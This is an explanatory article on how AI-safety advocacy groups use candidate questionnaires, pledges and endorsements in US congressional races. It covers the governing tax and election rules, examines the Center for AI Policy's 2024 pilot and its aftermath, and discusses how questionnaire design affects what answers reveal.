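# Candidate questionnaires and endorsements on AI safety in US congressional elections

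## What candidate questionnaires and endorsements are, and what the law allows

A candidate questionnaire is a set of written policy questions that a group sends to people running for office. An endorsement is a group's public statement that voters should elect a named candidate. American interest groups have long used both to press causes such as gun rights, abortion and the environment. Groups that work on AI safety have tried both in races for the US Congress since 2024, starting with a pilot by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. Better-funded efforts followed ahead of the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. AI safety means preventing serious harm from AI systems, especially the most advanced ones. Some groups include damage to children's mental health or the loss of jobs, while others focus mainly on catastrophes.

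### How a candidate wins a seat

Every two years voters elect all 435 members of the House of Representatives, each from a single district, and about a third of the 100 senators, each from a whole state. A primary normally selects the candidates for the general election in November. In most states each party holds its own primary, but a few states, including California, put all the candidates on one primary ballot and the top two advance.

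Most House districts are safe seats, which lean so far towards one party that its nominee is almost sure to win in November. Only a few dozen are competitive. A group that wants a different sort of member from a safe seat therefore has to act in the primary, where turnout is low and all the candidates share a party label. Voters there have less information to guide their choice, so a simple outside signal, which political scientists call a voting cue, can influence them more.

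A single-issue group can use questionnaires and endorsements to influence candidates during the campaign, instead of waiting to lobby whoever wins. Candidates want votes, money, volunteers and good press then, and many have not yet decided what they think about a new subject. But a group that backs the loser will spend the next two or six years lobbying someone it tried to keep out of Congress.

### What AI safety groups ask for, and why preemption divides them

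The requests are fairly stable. The groups want developers to test their most advanced systems for dangerous abilities before release, and outside auditors to check the results. They also want transparency, which usually means that companies publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and legal protection for employees who disclose dangers at their own company. Some also want limits on building the most advanced systems at all.

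Preemption means a federal law overriding state laws, here those on AI. Companies that operate nationally would rather follow one rule than fifty. Whether a safety group supports preemption depends on what would replace the state laws. If Congress passed strict testing requirements and overrode weaker state rules, many groups would consider that a good trade. If it overrode the state rules and put little in their place, the country would have less AI regulation than before. Groups that agree on the danger can still disagree about whether to bargain, because they have different expectations of what Congress would pass.

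In *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*, Urwin reports that President Trump's executive order on state AI laws upset some of his own supporters, who believe in states' rights. Urwin calls the order a ban on those laws, which is too strong, because an executive order directs federal agencies and a general override of state law would need an act of Congress. This is one reason both sides now care so much about who sits in Congress. Urwin describes two camps with election money. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, back Leading the Future, which favours light regulation. The committees of two former representatives, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, want stricter rules.

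### The tools

A questionnaire lets candidates answer in their own words, or at least choose among answers. For decades, the National Rifle Association, the largest gun-rights group, has sent candidates a questionnaire and used their replies to help determine the letter grades it gives them.

A pledge is a promise with fixed wording that candidates sign rather than answering in their own words. In the American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network's Cancer Promise, candidates for federal office commit to supporting yearly increases in cancer research funding, wider access to health care, and prevention. ACS CAN publishes the names of candidates who have signed and those who have "not yet responded", and tells readers that the list is not an endorsement. About half of the 62 candidates on one version of the list from the 2024 campaign had signed. A weakness of pledges is that they don't help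 voters choose when every candidate in a race signs, as both Senate candidates did in Maryland and in Wisconsin.

Scorecards rate sitting members of Congress on votes they have cast. The League of Conservation Voters has published one on environmental votes since the early 1970s. A candidate who has never held office has no votes to score, and even incumbents have few on subjects where Congress has rarely voted.

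A voter guide gives voters the candidates' positions or questions to ask them. Nonprofit VOTE, a group that promotes voting, notes in its advice for charities, *Candidate Questionnaires and Voter Guides* (2026), that people use the term both for candidates' printed replies to a questionnaire and for compilations from websites and other public sources, which require no contact with the candidates. For example, the Maine Right to Life Committee, an anti-abortion group, published guides to congressional candidates' positions on "pro-life" issues, as Judge Boudin recounted in *Clifton v. Federal Election Commission* (1997).

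An endorsement goes further by recommending a candidate. The Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, endorses candidates for the House and the Senate.

### From a question to conduct in office

A group sends candidates a questionnaire. The candidate, or more likely a staff member, answers it or ignores it. The group publishes the answers or uses them to decide on an endorsement. Some voters notice, and some of those may vote differently. The candidate may also begin to talk about AI on the campaign trail. Once in office, the winner may act on AI by sponsoring bills, voting and questioning witnesses at hearings. Each step can fail on its own, and success at one, such as a high response rate, is weak evidence of success at the next.

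People who run these projects have three aims, which they often blur. One is to inform voters, which works if voters know more on election day, whoever wins. Another is to elect allies, which works only if the group's support changes who wins. The last is to make candidates form a position, which doesn't depend on voters. A campaign manager who receives ten questions about AI has to find out what the candidate thinks, possibly for the first time. Nonprofit VOTE recommends questionnaires partly as a way to let candidates know what a community cares about.

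The aims also require different designs. A guide for undecided voters should not hint at a right answer, but a group looking for allies has to sort the answers into good and bad. US law treats these two activities very differently, depending on who does them.

### What a charity may ask and publish

The tax code classifies nonprofits by the paragraph that exempts them from tax. A 501(c)(3) is a charity, church, university or research institute. Its donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, and in exchange it must stay out of elections. *Election Year Activities and the Prohibition on Political Campaign Intervention* (2006), a fact sheet that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has since archived, says these organizations are absolutely prohibited from participating, directly or indirectly, in any campaign for or against any candidate, and that those that do so can lose their exemption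 and owe excise taxes.

Educating voters is a different matter, and the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 78-248* (1978) distinguishes between the two. A revenue ruling is the agency's published view of how the law applies to a given set of facts, and this one covers four hypothetical organisations.

Organization A can lawfully publish the voting records of all members of Congress on a wide range of subjects, without comment. Organization B can also lawfully send every candidate for governor a questionnaire on a wide variety of issues, chosen for their importance to the electorate as a whole, and print all the replies in an unbiased guide. Organization C does much the same, but it loses its tax exemption because some of its questions show a bias on certain issues.

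Organization D is the example that should concern an AI charity. It works on land conservation and publishes a factual guide to incumbents' votes on selected conservation issues. It does not tell anyone how to vote, but it distributes the guide widely during the campaign. The IRS concluded that concentrating on "a narrow range of issues" in this way amounted to taking part in a political campaign.

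So a charity devoted to AI safety can write neutral questions and still break the rules if they are all about AI and the guide reaches the general electorate in October. The IRS judges each case on all its facts and circumstances, and neither this ruling nor its later ones sets a minimum number of topics. Nonprofit VOTE interprets the requirement generously, allowing questions on a broad range of issues or on diverse topics within one area, such as education or immigration reform. Under that interpretation, a questionnaire about AI that covers schools, jobs, electricity prices, defence and safety testing might pass. But this is practitioners' advice, and the ruling on Organization D is a greater obstacle than the advice suggests. A charity could also limit its guide's circulation or avoid distributing it during the election season. The IRS relaxed its position on voting records in a later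 ruling, in 1980. Its *Published guidance on political campaign activity of 501(c)(3) organizations* summarises that ruling as describing when a charity may publish incumbents' votes on the charity's own issues.

A charity may not collect pledges from candidates. In *Rev. Rul. 76-456* (1976), the IRS let a group that promoted a code of fair campaign practices keep its tax exemption because it publicised the code without asking candidates to sign. The agency reasoned that if the group had asked, the names of those who signed or refused could have influenced voters, and the request itself would have counted as intervention. Fair campaigning is an uncontroversial cause, so a pledge on AI is unlikely to be treated more leniently. The Cancer Promise is lawful because the network that runs it is a 501(c)(4) separate from the cancer charity.

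In the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 2007-41* (2007) the agency worked through 21 further situations. Several bear on this subject:

- When a charity hosts candidates at a forum, one factor is whether it asks them to agree or disagree with its own positions.
- A charity may post an unbiased voter guide on its website, with links to every candidate's campaign site in the same neutral wording. It answers for the links it chooses, so a link to another group's endorsement page carries risk.
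- The head of a charity may endorse a candidate as a private person. The same sentence in the charity's newsletter is a violation, even if the head pays for that part of the issue.
- Criticising a candidate's position near an election can be lawful if the timing follows a scheduled vote in Congress. It becomes intervention when no vote is pending and the issue already divides the candidates.

The practical advice follows from these rulings. Bolder Advocacy's *Candidate Questionnaires and Voter Guides* (2018), a fact sheet from a programme that trains nonprofits in election law, advises charities to write to all candidates, prefer open questions, print replies unedited, and put no plus or minus signs beside them. If a candidate does not reply, the charity can describe that person's position from public sources, with citations. Advisers disagree about what to do when only one candidate answers.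 Nonprofit VOTE rules out publication because it would look like support for that candidate, while Bolder Advocacy only urges care.

### What a 501(c)(4) and a super PAC may add

A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, also pays no tax on most of its income, but its donors get no deduction. In return, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code* (2024), it may lobby without limit and may engage in campaigns, provided that campaigning is not its primary activity. The rule on campaigning comes from the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 81-95* (1981), under which campaign spending can make part of the organisation's investment income taxable.

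"Primary" has no fixed definition. Bolder Advocacy's *Election Year Activities for 501c4 Social Welfare Organizations* (2018) suggests that a cautious group keep political spending below 30 to 40 percent of its total spending. Some would say anything under half is fine, but the IRS can also consider volunteer activity, so a group that spends little but sends hundreds of people to knock on doors is not clearly safe.

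Within that limit, a 501(c)(4) can ask loaded questions, collect pledges, grade the answers and endorse candidates. It can also pay for independent expenditures, which support or oppose a candidate without coordinating with any campaign. Alliance for Justice's *Election Year Activities for 501(c)(4) Social Welfare Organizations* traces this freedom to *Citizens United v. FEC*, the 2010 Supreme Court decision that opened such spending to corporations, including most nonprofits. A 501(c)(4) may not give money to a candidate for Congress, however. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, tells corporations and unions that the ban on corporate contributions still stands. A 501(c)(4) that wants to contribute to candidates has to set up a connected PAC, a separate committee with its own fund.

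A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money but may not give to a candidate or coordinate its spending with one. Its whole purpose is to elect people, so it doesn't have to keep politics from being its primary activity. It must report its donors to the FEC. A 501(c)(4) generally doesn't have to name its donors publicly, and it can give to a super PAC. The super PAC's report then names the nonprofit but not the nonprofit's donors.

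### Why an answer does not count as coordination

Both kinds of group depend on staying independent of the campaigns they support. A questionnaire appears to threaten that independence because the group and the candidate communicate about the candidate's positions, and the group may later buy advertisements on the same theme.

Section 109.21 of the federal election regulations, *What is a “coordinated communication”?* (in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition), treats a communication as coordinated only if it meets three tests. First, someone other than the campaign pays for it. Second, its content is of a listed kind, such as an open call to vote for a candidate, or any public mention of a House or Senate candidate in their own district or state within 90 days of the election (from 5 August for the November 2026 election). Third, the parties have acted in one of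 several listed ways. The candidate may have asked for the communication or agreed to it, taken a material part in decisions about it, or discussed it with the group and passed on information about the campaign's plans or needs that shaped it. Sharing a consultant or hiring a former campaign employee can also count. Spending that meets all three tests is an in-kind contribution (a gift of goods or services), which corporations and super PACs may not make.

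Under paragraph (f) of the same section, a candidate's answer to a question about their positions on legislative or policy issues does not meet any of the conduct standards. This exemption does not cover "a discussion of campaign plans, projects, activities, or needs".

An earlier FEC rule let groups that published voter guides contact candidates only in writing, and candidates could reply only in writing. The Maine Right to Life Committee sued and won in *Clifton*. When the FEC rewrote its rules, commenters asked for an exception that respected that decision. The FEC's *Coordinated and Independent Expenditures* (2003) explains that the commissioners added paragraph (f) so that preparing a voter guide would not count as coordination. They also dropped the writing requirement, so groups can question candidates by phone.

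A companion rule, section 114.4(c) in the eCFR, covers publications by unions and corporations, including nonprofit corporations. They can distribute a voter guide without its cost counting as a contribution or expenditure if they meet either of two sets of conditions. The first is that they prepare the guide without cooperating with any candidate and don't call for anyone's election or defeat. The second adds requirements that candidates get an equal opportunity to respond and equal prominence, and that any scoring not amount to an electioneering message. A 501(c)(4) that meets the first set can therefore grade candidates and stay within election law. A charity can't rely on this rule alone, because the tax rules still apply to it.

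Federal election rules allow a corporation to endorse a candidate and announce the endorsement to the public. The cost of the announcement does not count as a contribution or expenditure if the corporation does not coordinate it with the candidate and spends only a trivial sum. A press release sent only to the reporters it usually contacts meets the spending condition. For charities, the rules refer to the tax code, which prohibits them from endorsing candidates.

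### Ten questions, three senders

Suppose Adams and Baker are running for a competitive House seat. In September 2026, each receives ten questions about AI, including testing, audits, whistleblowers and preemption. Adams answers all ten, but Baker does not reply.

| What the sender wants to do | 501(c)(3) | 501(c)(4) | Super PAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the questions | Yes, to both candidates and in neutral words; ten questions on AI alone are risky in a widely distributed guide | Yes, in any words | Yes, in any words |
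| Ask for a signed pledge | No | Yes | Yes |
| Publish Adams's replies alone | No, on Nonprofit VOTE's advice | Yes | Yes |
| Mark the replies as good or bad | No | Yes | Yes |
| Endorse Adams | No | Yes, if campaigning is not its primary activity | Yes |
| Pay for advertisements urging a vote for Adams | No | Yes, independently and within the same limit | Yes, independently and without limit |
| Give money to Adams's campaign | No | Only through a connected PAC | No |

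The wording of the questions would differ too. A charity would ask what role, if any, the federal government should have in testing advanced AI systems. A 501(c)(4) may ask whether Adams will vote for mandatory testing and show her which answer it prefers.

Suppose someone from the 501(c)(4) phones to clarify Adams's reply on preemption, and her campaign manager explains it. Paragraph (f) covers that conversation, so the group's legal position doesn't change. But suppose the manager then mentions that the campaign has run out of money for mail in the northern half of the district. If the group later pays for mail urging those voters to elect Adams, the mailing may well be an illegal contribution. The problem would come from the remark about what the campaign needed, not from the ten answers, and a super PAC would face the same problem.

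Once Adams's replies are public, anyone can use them. A super PAC that never contacted her can base an advertisement on her answer about whistleblowers, and the FEC's tests for material involvement and substantial discussion exclude information from public sources. An endorsing group can likewise use a charity's neutral guide if the charity prepared it for voters and not as a service to that group.

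## The Center for AI Policy's questionnaire and endorsements in 2024

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was an advocacy group in Washington that lasted about two years. Four volunteers with no political experience launched it in June 2023, according to Jason Green-Lowe, who later became its executive director, and it never had more than ten full-time employees. In *Introducing the Center for AI Policy*, the group's founders said they wanted to give the US government a "stop button for AI". They proposed a federal authority that would license advanced systems, monitor the hardware and, in a clear emergency, shut down development.

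CAIP was a 501(c)(4), so it could endorse candidates. In the autumn of 2024 it endorsed two, after reviewing campaign websites and sending out a questionnaire that both had answered. It later pointed to something one of them had done in office. Two candidates are too few to show whether the method works, but CAIP attempted every step, so its experience is a good way to see how hard each step is to check.

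### Thirty campaign websites

In late August 2024, before it asked candidates any questions, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) reviewed their campaign websites and rated each candidate red, yellow or green. CAIP's *Campaign AI Scorecard* (2024) used red for sites that did not mention AI, yellow for sites that mentioned it without a specific proposal, and green for sites with at least one specific policy proposal. CAIP's *Stoplight Report* (2024), dated 11 September, reported that only 4 of 30 websites had a clear position on AI policy and that most never mentioned the subject.

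CAIP sampled the two main candidates in each of 13 Senate races, plus the Democratic and Republican nominees for president and vice president. It chose Senate races in battleground states and races for open seats. The 30 candidates probably had 28 websites between them, since running mates normally share a site and CAIP referred to the Harris and Trump campaigns' sites. This hardly changes the finding, although a green presidential site might have been counted twice among the four.

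A more serious limit is that CAIP reviewed no candidates for the 435 House seats, which make up most of Congress. A green light also doesn't mean that a candidate cared about safety. CAIP said it neither approved nor disapproved of anyone's position, and a promise to repeal every rule on AI would have earned a green under its criteria. A senator who had worked on AI bills for a year but didn't mention them on their website would have received a red.

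CAIP compared its count with opinion polls, including one from October 2023 in which 77 percent of Americans wanted the government to work on preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes from AI. It concluded that the campaigns were ignoring the public. That may be right, but campaigns may also have judged that people who tell pollsters they worry about AI still vote on issues like prices or abortion. We can't tell which is true from polls about worry. In *Presidential Candidates Disappointingly Quiet on AI* (2024), CAIP complained that AI came up only once in the September 2024 presidential debate, when Kamala Harris mentioned keeping America's lead over China.

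CAIP also meant the review to change the campaigns' behaviour. It encouraged voters to call or email candidates who had received a red light, and it offered to meet any campaign looking for ideas. A second count in late October would have shown whether any of the sites had changed, but the group's publications list, *CAIP work*, includes none up to mid-January 2025.

### The questionnaire and the two endorsements

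CAIP then questioned candidates directly through its AI Safety Questionnaire, which it described as a small pilot covering "notable races". On 30 October 2024, six days before the election, the Center for AI Policy (2024) announced two endorsements. It endorsed Tom Kean Jr., a Republican defending a competitive House seat in New Jersey's 7th district, and Caroline Gleich, a Democrat running for the Senate in Utah who had been among the 30 names in the website review.

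In its announcement, CAIP did not print the questions, name the other races, or say how many campaigns it had approached or how many had replied. CAIP said it had based the endorsements on the two candidates' "participation" in the questionnaire, so without the number of replies, readers cannot tell whether it chose the two from a larger group or endorsed everyone who replied.

In an answer that CAIP quoted at some length, Kean wrote that Congress should help establish cybersecurity guidelines that require companies to keep "minimum baseline protections". These could include mandatory encryption, regular security audits and controls on who has access to sensitive information. The purpose was to protect American companies against cyberattacks by "Chinese entities", which he said had a long history of stealing intellectual property. His answer is more specific than most campaign answers on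 a new subject, although "guidelines that require" leaves some doubt about whether he wanted a binding law.

The announcement gives only a paraphrase of Gleich's answers: as a senator, she intended to vigorously oversee AI development in the public and private sectors. Green-Lowe praised her "enthusiasm and support for AI safety". For Kean, he instead cited work Kean had already done in Congress, especially on the AI Labeling Act, which aimed to make it clearer to people when they are looking at, or talking to, something an AI system produced.

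These positions fall far short of what CAIP wanted from Congress. According to Green-Lowe, the group worried most about biological weapons, runaway improvement in AI systems, and a gradual loss of human power. Its main proposal was mandatory audits of the most advanced systems, with a government office that could block a system's release. Labels on AI-generated content don't address any of these concerns. Better cybersecurity is relevant, because a thief could use a stolen model without following the rules that bind the company that built it, but Kean justified his answer by citing intellectual property theft.

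Perhaps no candidate with a chance of winning would have backed CAIP's full programme in 2024, and a new group has to work with the allies it can find. Still, a voter who inferred from the endorsement that Kean supported strong AI safety legislation would have gone well beyond the evidence. Green-Lowe later described Kean and Gleich as candidates who had "pledged to promote AI safety if elected". That fairly describes Gleich's stated intention, but the announcement contains no promise from Kean, only an opinion about cybersecurity.

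Kean held his seat, beating the Democrat Susan Altman by 5 points (The Center Square, *Rebecca Bennett wins Democratic primary, will take on U.S. Rep. Tom Kean*, 2026). Gleich lost to the Republican John Curtis by roughly 30 points. CAIP is unlikely to have affected either result. It announced no advertising or other spending for the two candidates, and many people in both states had already voted by 30 October. By endorsing Gleich, CAIP had also opposed Curtis, who would hold the Utah seat for the next six years, although such a quiet endorsement may not have hurt its relationship with him much.

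### Kean's letters to the AI companies

The group's best claim to influence is a letter Kean sent on 11 December 2024, five weeks after the election. He wrote to the chief executives of major American AI companies about the voluntary commitments they had made to the White House. Green-Lowe said the following year that Kean had posed "sharp questions" and that his letter "echoed some of the language that we used in our candidate survey". If so, the questionnaire influenced an official act directly, rather than through voters.

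*Kean Urges AI Companies to Tackle Security Risks Amid Rising Threats* (2024), from Rep. Tom Kean Jr.'s office, summarises the letters. Kean called for immediate congressional oversight. He asked each company to explain in detail how it prevents security breaches, and to clarify how it was meeting its commitments and "fostering a culture of security". He cited three incidents: a Google employee who allegedly passed trade secrets to Chinese companies, a hacker who got into OpenAI's systems, and Chinese firms' use of AI models that Meta had released openly.

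Green-Lowe did not quote the language he had in mind, and CAIP's endorsement announcement includes Kean's answer but not the question. Outsiders therefore can't compare the questions with the letters directly, but they can compare the letters with Kean's answer and with what CAIP was publishing at the time.

| | Kean's survey answer, October 2024 | Kean's letters, December 2024 | CAIP's publications, July to September 2024 |
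|---|---|---|---|
| Main threat | Chinese entities stealing intellectual property | Foreign theft of American technology, above all by China | Rival states copying American inventions |
| What companies should do | Meet minimum standards of protection | Explain how they prevent breaches and keep their commitments | Report their cybersecurity practices against set measures |
| What Congress should do | Help establish cybersecurity guidelines | Begin oversight immediately | Agree on cybersecurity standards |
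| The breach at OpenAI | Absent from the quoted answer | One of three incidents cited | Subject of an article on 12 July |

The letters raise the same concern about China as Kean's own answer, but are otherwise closer to CAIP's articles. On 1 August, for instance, CAIP had proposed that AI companies report on their security, which is roughly what Kean asked them to do. Judging by his office's summary, he did not repeat his own ideas about encryption and audits. This gives Green-Lowe's claim some support.

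But CAIP had other ways of reaching Kean's staff. Green-Lowe says his lobbyists met most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate about once a quarter, and CAIP also sent out a weekly newsletter. If the letters did use CAIP's language, it could have come from a meeting in the spring. In that case, the letters would be a success for ordinary lobbying and not evidence of whether questionnaires work.

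Kean might also have written the letters without CAIP's help. He had worked on AI bills before he saw the questionnaire, and CAIP endorsed him partly for that reason. Some candidates who are already active on AI can be expected to stay active after a group endorses them. Chinese espionage was also clearly a concern of his own, since he raised it in an answer about AI safety, where other candidates might have written about jobs or deepfakes.

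Letters of this kind are also a routine tool in Congress. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, wrote to AI companies about security in April 2023 and again that August, a month after the first companies had made their commitments. In the August letter, published by his office, he said the commitments covered much of what he had asked for in April. It went to the seven companies that had signed and to six that hadn't, according to The Record's *Senator calls on Google, OpenAI and others to commit to AI safeguards*. In July 2024 Warner and four other senators demanded details of OpenAI's safety and security measures. In April 2026, after CAIP had closed, Sen. Jim Banks's office (2026) published nine letters asking AI companies how they guard against Chinese spies and untrustworthy employees. CAIP had reviewed the website of Banks, a Republican, in 2024 but had not endorsed him.

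When the five senators wrote to OpenAI, CAIP published a statement applauding them the same day. Its publication list has articles from 10 and 12 December 2024, but nothing about Kean's letters. It seems odd for a group to recognise its own questions in a congressman's letter, six weeks after endorsing him, and not mention it. Perhaps the staff noticed later, or thought it more tactful to let Kean have the credit. I would not put much weight on this either way.

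Some fairly easily obtained evidence would settle whether the questionnaire inspired Kean's letters. The most useful would be the questionnaire itself, compared with the full letters. A shared phrase would be some evidence of influence if it did not also appear in the White House commitments, Warner's letters or news reports. For example, it would support a link if CAIP had asked candidates how they would foster "a culture of security". Dated drafts would also help, because the questionnaire can't have inspired letters that Kean's staff began before it arrived. The staff member who wrote the letters could say where the idea came from. With a list of everyone CAIP surveyed, one could also check whether the winners who had answered went on to write such letters more often than other members.

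Without that evidence, Kean would probably have pressed the companies about Chinese theft anyway, though CAIP may have supplied some of the wording or suggested using the commitments to raise the issue. Green-Lowe spoke only of an echo, but he listed it among CAIP's outcomes in a fundraising appeal, where a donor would naturally take it as an effect of CAIP's work.

In the letters, which CAIP may have prompted, Kean asked every company to explain in writing what steps it would take. It is unclear whether any company replied, and a letter from a single member of Congress does not oblige a company to do so.

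Kean served one more term. He missed almost four months of votes in 2026 while being treated for depression, which he disclosed when he returned in late June. In November he lost to the Democrat Rebecca Bennett. CBS News' *GOP Rep. Tom Kean Jr. ousted in New Jersey reelection bid* notes that the main super PAC for House Republicans had moved resources away from his race weeks earlier, and that Bennett had raised nearly $8.2 million to his $5.9 million. She led by more than 20 points in unofficial results, according to WHYY's *Democrat Rebecca Bennett defeats Republican incumbent in New Jersey’s 7th Congressional District*, which describes a campaign about the cost of living, tariffs and the war in Iran. Neither article mentions AI, so there is no sign that his interest in it won or lost him votes.

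### The dispute over CAIP's funding

CAIP was no longer operating when the 2026 endorsements were made. In May 2025 Green-Lowe appealed for money on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with people who fund work on AI risk. The group needed at least $1.6 million a year, almost all for salaries and health insurance, and had about $150,000 left. Without new money it would have to lay off all its staff at the end of the month.

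The shortage surprised him. In 2024 several donors had written six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call, and he had found hiring harder than raising money for salaries. In 2025 CAIP's funding fell by more than half. He named eight funders he had approached without success, including Open Philanthropy and Longview Philanthropy. By his account, none offered a specific criticism. They told him that other projects looked more promising, that politics no longer seemed an effective route to AI safety, or that third parties had advised against CAIP.

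Green-Lowe argues for funding advocacy because Congress can overrule even the largest companies and rarely repeals its own laws, whereas a new president can cancel an executive order within days. But Congress is slow and often acts only after a shock, as it did with the Patriot Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis. When a shock comes, he argues, congressional staff will turn to proposals they already understand and people they already know. Nobody can predict when that will happen, so the money pays for preparing in advance. He thinks the AI safety movement wasted one such opening in the spring of 2023, when prominent warnings about AI alarmed Congress and the movement had neither a bill nor a network ready.

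This argument is reasonable, but it makes advocacy very hard to evaluate, because if the payoff comes only in a crisis, a good group and a useless one look much the same until then. Donors have to rely on intermediate signs. Green-Lowe offered plenty: 406 meetings with congressional offices, 20 events, and edits that three offices had accepted into their draft bills. None of those bills passed, and he would not identify the offices because that would breach Washington's norms. The questionnaire and the two endorsements take up only two sentences of a long appeal, so the funders' refusals were a judgement on CAIP as a whole, and we can learn little from them about questionnaires as a method.

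One donor objected in the comments that CAIP's accomplishments were hard to verify. He had searched for most of its staff on AI safety forums and found little trace of them. He thought it would be strange if a nearly unknown account could ask for $1.6 million and get it. Another commenter warned more generally that when every major funder has passed on a group, they may know something that they have good reasons not to say in public, so a small donor should be wary.

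Green-Lowe conceded that CAIP should perhaps have posted on those forums earlier, but he rejected the rest of the criticism. He had met the donor in person in 2023 and then, at the donor's request, sent him a 15-page document estimating CAIP's effect in "microdooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of an AI catastrophe. Past and prospective donors also received an annual report with links to press coverage. He said that anyone who doubted the group's access to Congress could have come to a meeting, and that no one had ever complained. He added that the funders had only "vibes" to go on, since they told him that other groups were more cost-effective but couldn't or wouldn't say which effects those groups produced more cheaply. The donor accepted that his comment might have been too harsh and said that funders should publish their reasons.

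Green-Lowe is more convincing about openness, but his reply mostly shows that CAIP was active. A donor who sat in on a meeting would learn that it took place, but not whether it changed anything. Kean's letters, however, were public, so Green-Lowe could have printed the survey questions next to them and let readers judge the resemblance.

CAIP closed despite the appeal. A former employee later wrote that funders had set the bar for advocacy too high, but also blamed CAIP's own mistakes, chiefly hiring too quickly and disagreeing about direction, which contributed to the early departure of two founding members. The same writer said nobody really knew whether the work had made a difference. In October 2024, CAIP had said it would survey more campaigns in future federal elections, but it closed before the next one.

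## How a questionnaire is written and how its answers can be read

CAIP's pilot covered only what it called "notable races". In February 2026 Public First Action, a much better-funded advocacy group, announced a wider effort. It is the group of former representatives Chris Stewart and Brad Carson, who want stricter AI rules. According to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate*, it has ties to three PACs (one Republican, one Democratic and one bipartisan) and had that week gained the backing of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

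The group planned to question candidates for the House, the Senate, governor and state attorney general. The questions would cover transparency, child protection, effects on workers, national security, whistleblower protection, and how federal and state policymakers should divide responsibility for AI.

Including state offices makes sense because Congress had passed no major AI law and the states were writing their own. But it makes the questions harder to write, because a candidate for the House can say whether she would cosponsor a particular bill in Congress and a candidate for governor can't. One form for all four offices will therefore tend to ask about general aims.

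Public First Action told Axios that its questionnaire was meant to find out where candidates stand and to make AI a standard campaign topic instead of an afterthought. Even an unanswered questionnaire may help a little with the second purpose if the campaign debates it first.

No public copy of the questions, count of the replies, or set of published answers has turned up. The group also took sides before it could have received many replies. In the same week, it ran an advertisement in Tennessee supporting two of Senator Marsha Blackburn's bills, and the Republican PAC advertised in Nebraska for Senator Pete Ricketts, who wants to restrict foreign adversaries' access to AI chips. The group could look up both senators' records, so a questionnaire was less useful for them than for candidates who have never held office.

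### Whom to ask, and when

Vote Smart, a nonprofit that collects information about politicians, has surveyed candidates in every election since 1992. For the 2020 election, it approached all congressional candidates, including those from minor parties, over ten months. Vote Smart's *76% of Congressional Candidates Flunk Courage Test* (2020) says the group contacted each candidate up to 14 times by phone, email and letter.

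Few AI groups have the resources for that, so they have to choose which candidates to write to. If a group writes only to candidates it expects to agree with, a high reply rate will mean little, and the group will learn nothing about the other candidates. It would do better to pick a few races in advance and write to every candidate in them.

The Jewish United Fund (JUF) in Chicago combines its questionnaire with a meeting. According to JUF's *Candidate Questionnaires US House District 8* (2026), the group invited every candidate it could find contact details for and sent the questionnaire to those who agreed to meet. It then printed the replies exactly as submitted. The meeting gives campaigns a reason to fill in the form and lets JUF hear the candidates as well as read their answers. But readers can't tell whether a missing candidate turned down the meeting or never returned the form.

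In a safe seat, the primary effectively decides who wins, so a group that waits until after it is too late to influence the result. JUF held its meetings in December and January, well before the Illinois primary on 17 March. Public First Action announced its questionnaire in mid-February, less than three weeks before the Texas primary but months before many other states' primaries.

Waiting until the nominees are chosen leaves fewer people to ask, and they have more staff and more settled views. But late questions may get late answers, or none. *Should Congress rein in AI?* (2026), a survey of candidates in Virginia's 5th district by the local news site Charlottesville Tomorrow, appeared on 28 September, after early voting had started. The incumbent, John McGuire, had not yet replied.

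### Open questions and yes-or-no questions

An open question can show what a candidate cares about before anyone mentions AI. The *2026 Election Questionnaire* (2026) from Shaw Local, an Illinois newspaper group, asked House candidates to name their top three legislative priorities. Sam Polan, a Democrat running in the 9th district, chose affordability, protecting democracy and the rule of law, and competent government. He may well support strict rules on AI, but he didn't list them among his top three priorities. A questionnaire entirely about AI can't measure salience this way, because the sender has already raised the subject.

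Open questions about AI show which part of the subject a candidate has in mind. Axios's *AI+ Government* (2026) described four Democrats who were already campaigning on AI in February. All four could honestly say yes if a group asked whether Congress should do more about AI, but they had different concerns. Mallory McMorrow, running for the Senate in Michigan, wanted to ban mobile phones in classrooms and stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. Luke Bronin in Connecticut talked about retraining workers and taxing AI-driven wealth to spread it. Evan Turnage in Mississippi was interested in how government should regulate AI. Only Alex Bores in New York had a plan that, in Axios's summary, included the safety of the most advanced models.

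Open answers are also hard to classify. Virginia's public radio and television stations sent congressional candidates a survey of 15 questions, some of them on AI and data centres. Hagi (2026), in *Find your congressional candidates' platforms in this statewide voter guide*, reports that Beth Macy, the Democratic challenger in the 6th district, filled it out. In remarks broadcast with the story, Macy complained that pupils use AI to cheat and never learn to read, that data centres will destroy land and water, and that a handful of billionaires want to control the future. She is clearly hostile to the AI industry, but her remarks don't show whether she would vote to make companies test their models for dangerous abilities.

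Yes-or-no questions avoid this problem, and they are quick to answer and easy to compare. But the person who writes the question supplies most of the answer's content. End Citizens United, a group that wants less money in politics, sends candidates a list of named bills with short descriptions and asks for a yes or no on each. End Citizens United (2024) describes a ban on stock trading by members of Congress as preventing them from "benefiting from insider information", and few candidates will answer no to a ban described that way. The form also identifies the bill by its number from the Congress that ended in January 2023. Bills expire when a Congress ends, so a yes in 2024 could only mean support for some future version.

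A question's wording can make the answers hard to interpret even when the questioner isn't looking for allies. The Texas Tribune (2026) asked the Republican candidates for the Senate in Texas whether the federal government should preempt states from regulating AI. It introduced the question by arguing that a patchwork of state rules would hold back innovation, and gave no opposing argument. It also did not say what federal rules, if any, would replace the state ones, which is the point that divides safety groups on preemption. A candidate who wanted strict federal testing and one who wanted no regulation at all could both have answered yes.

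Many surveys still leave AI out. Citizens Count's *2026 Federal Candidate Survey* (2026), from a nonprofit in New Hampshire, lists 34 questions, including one about a law on shipping between American ports, but none about AI. The group chooses issues partly from suggestions by its online community and partly from candidates' own platforms. To make AI a standard topic, Public First Action would have to get it into surveys like this one.

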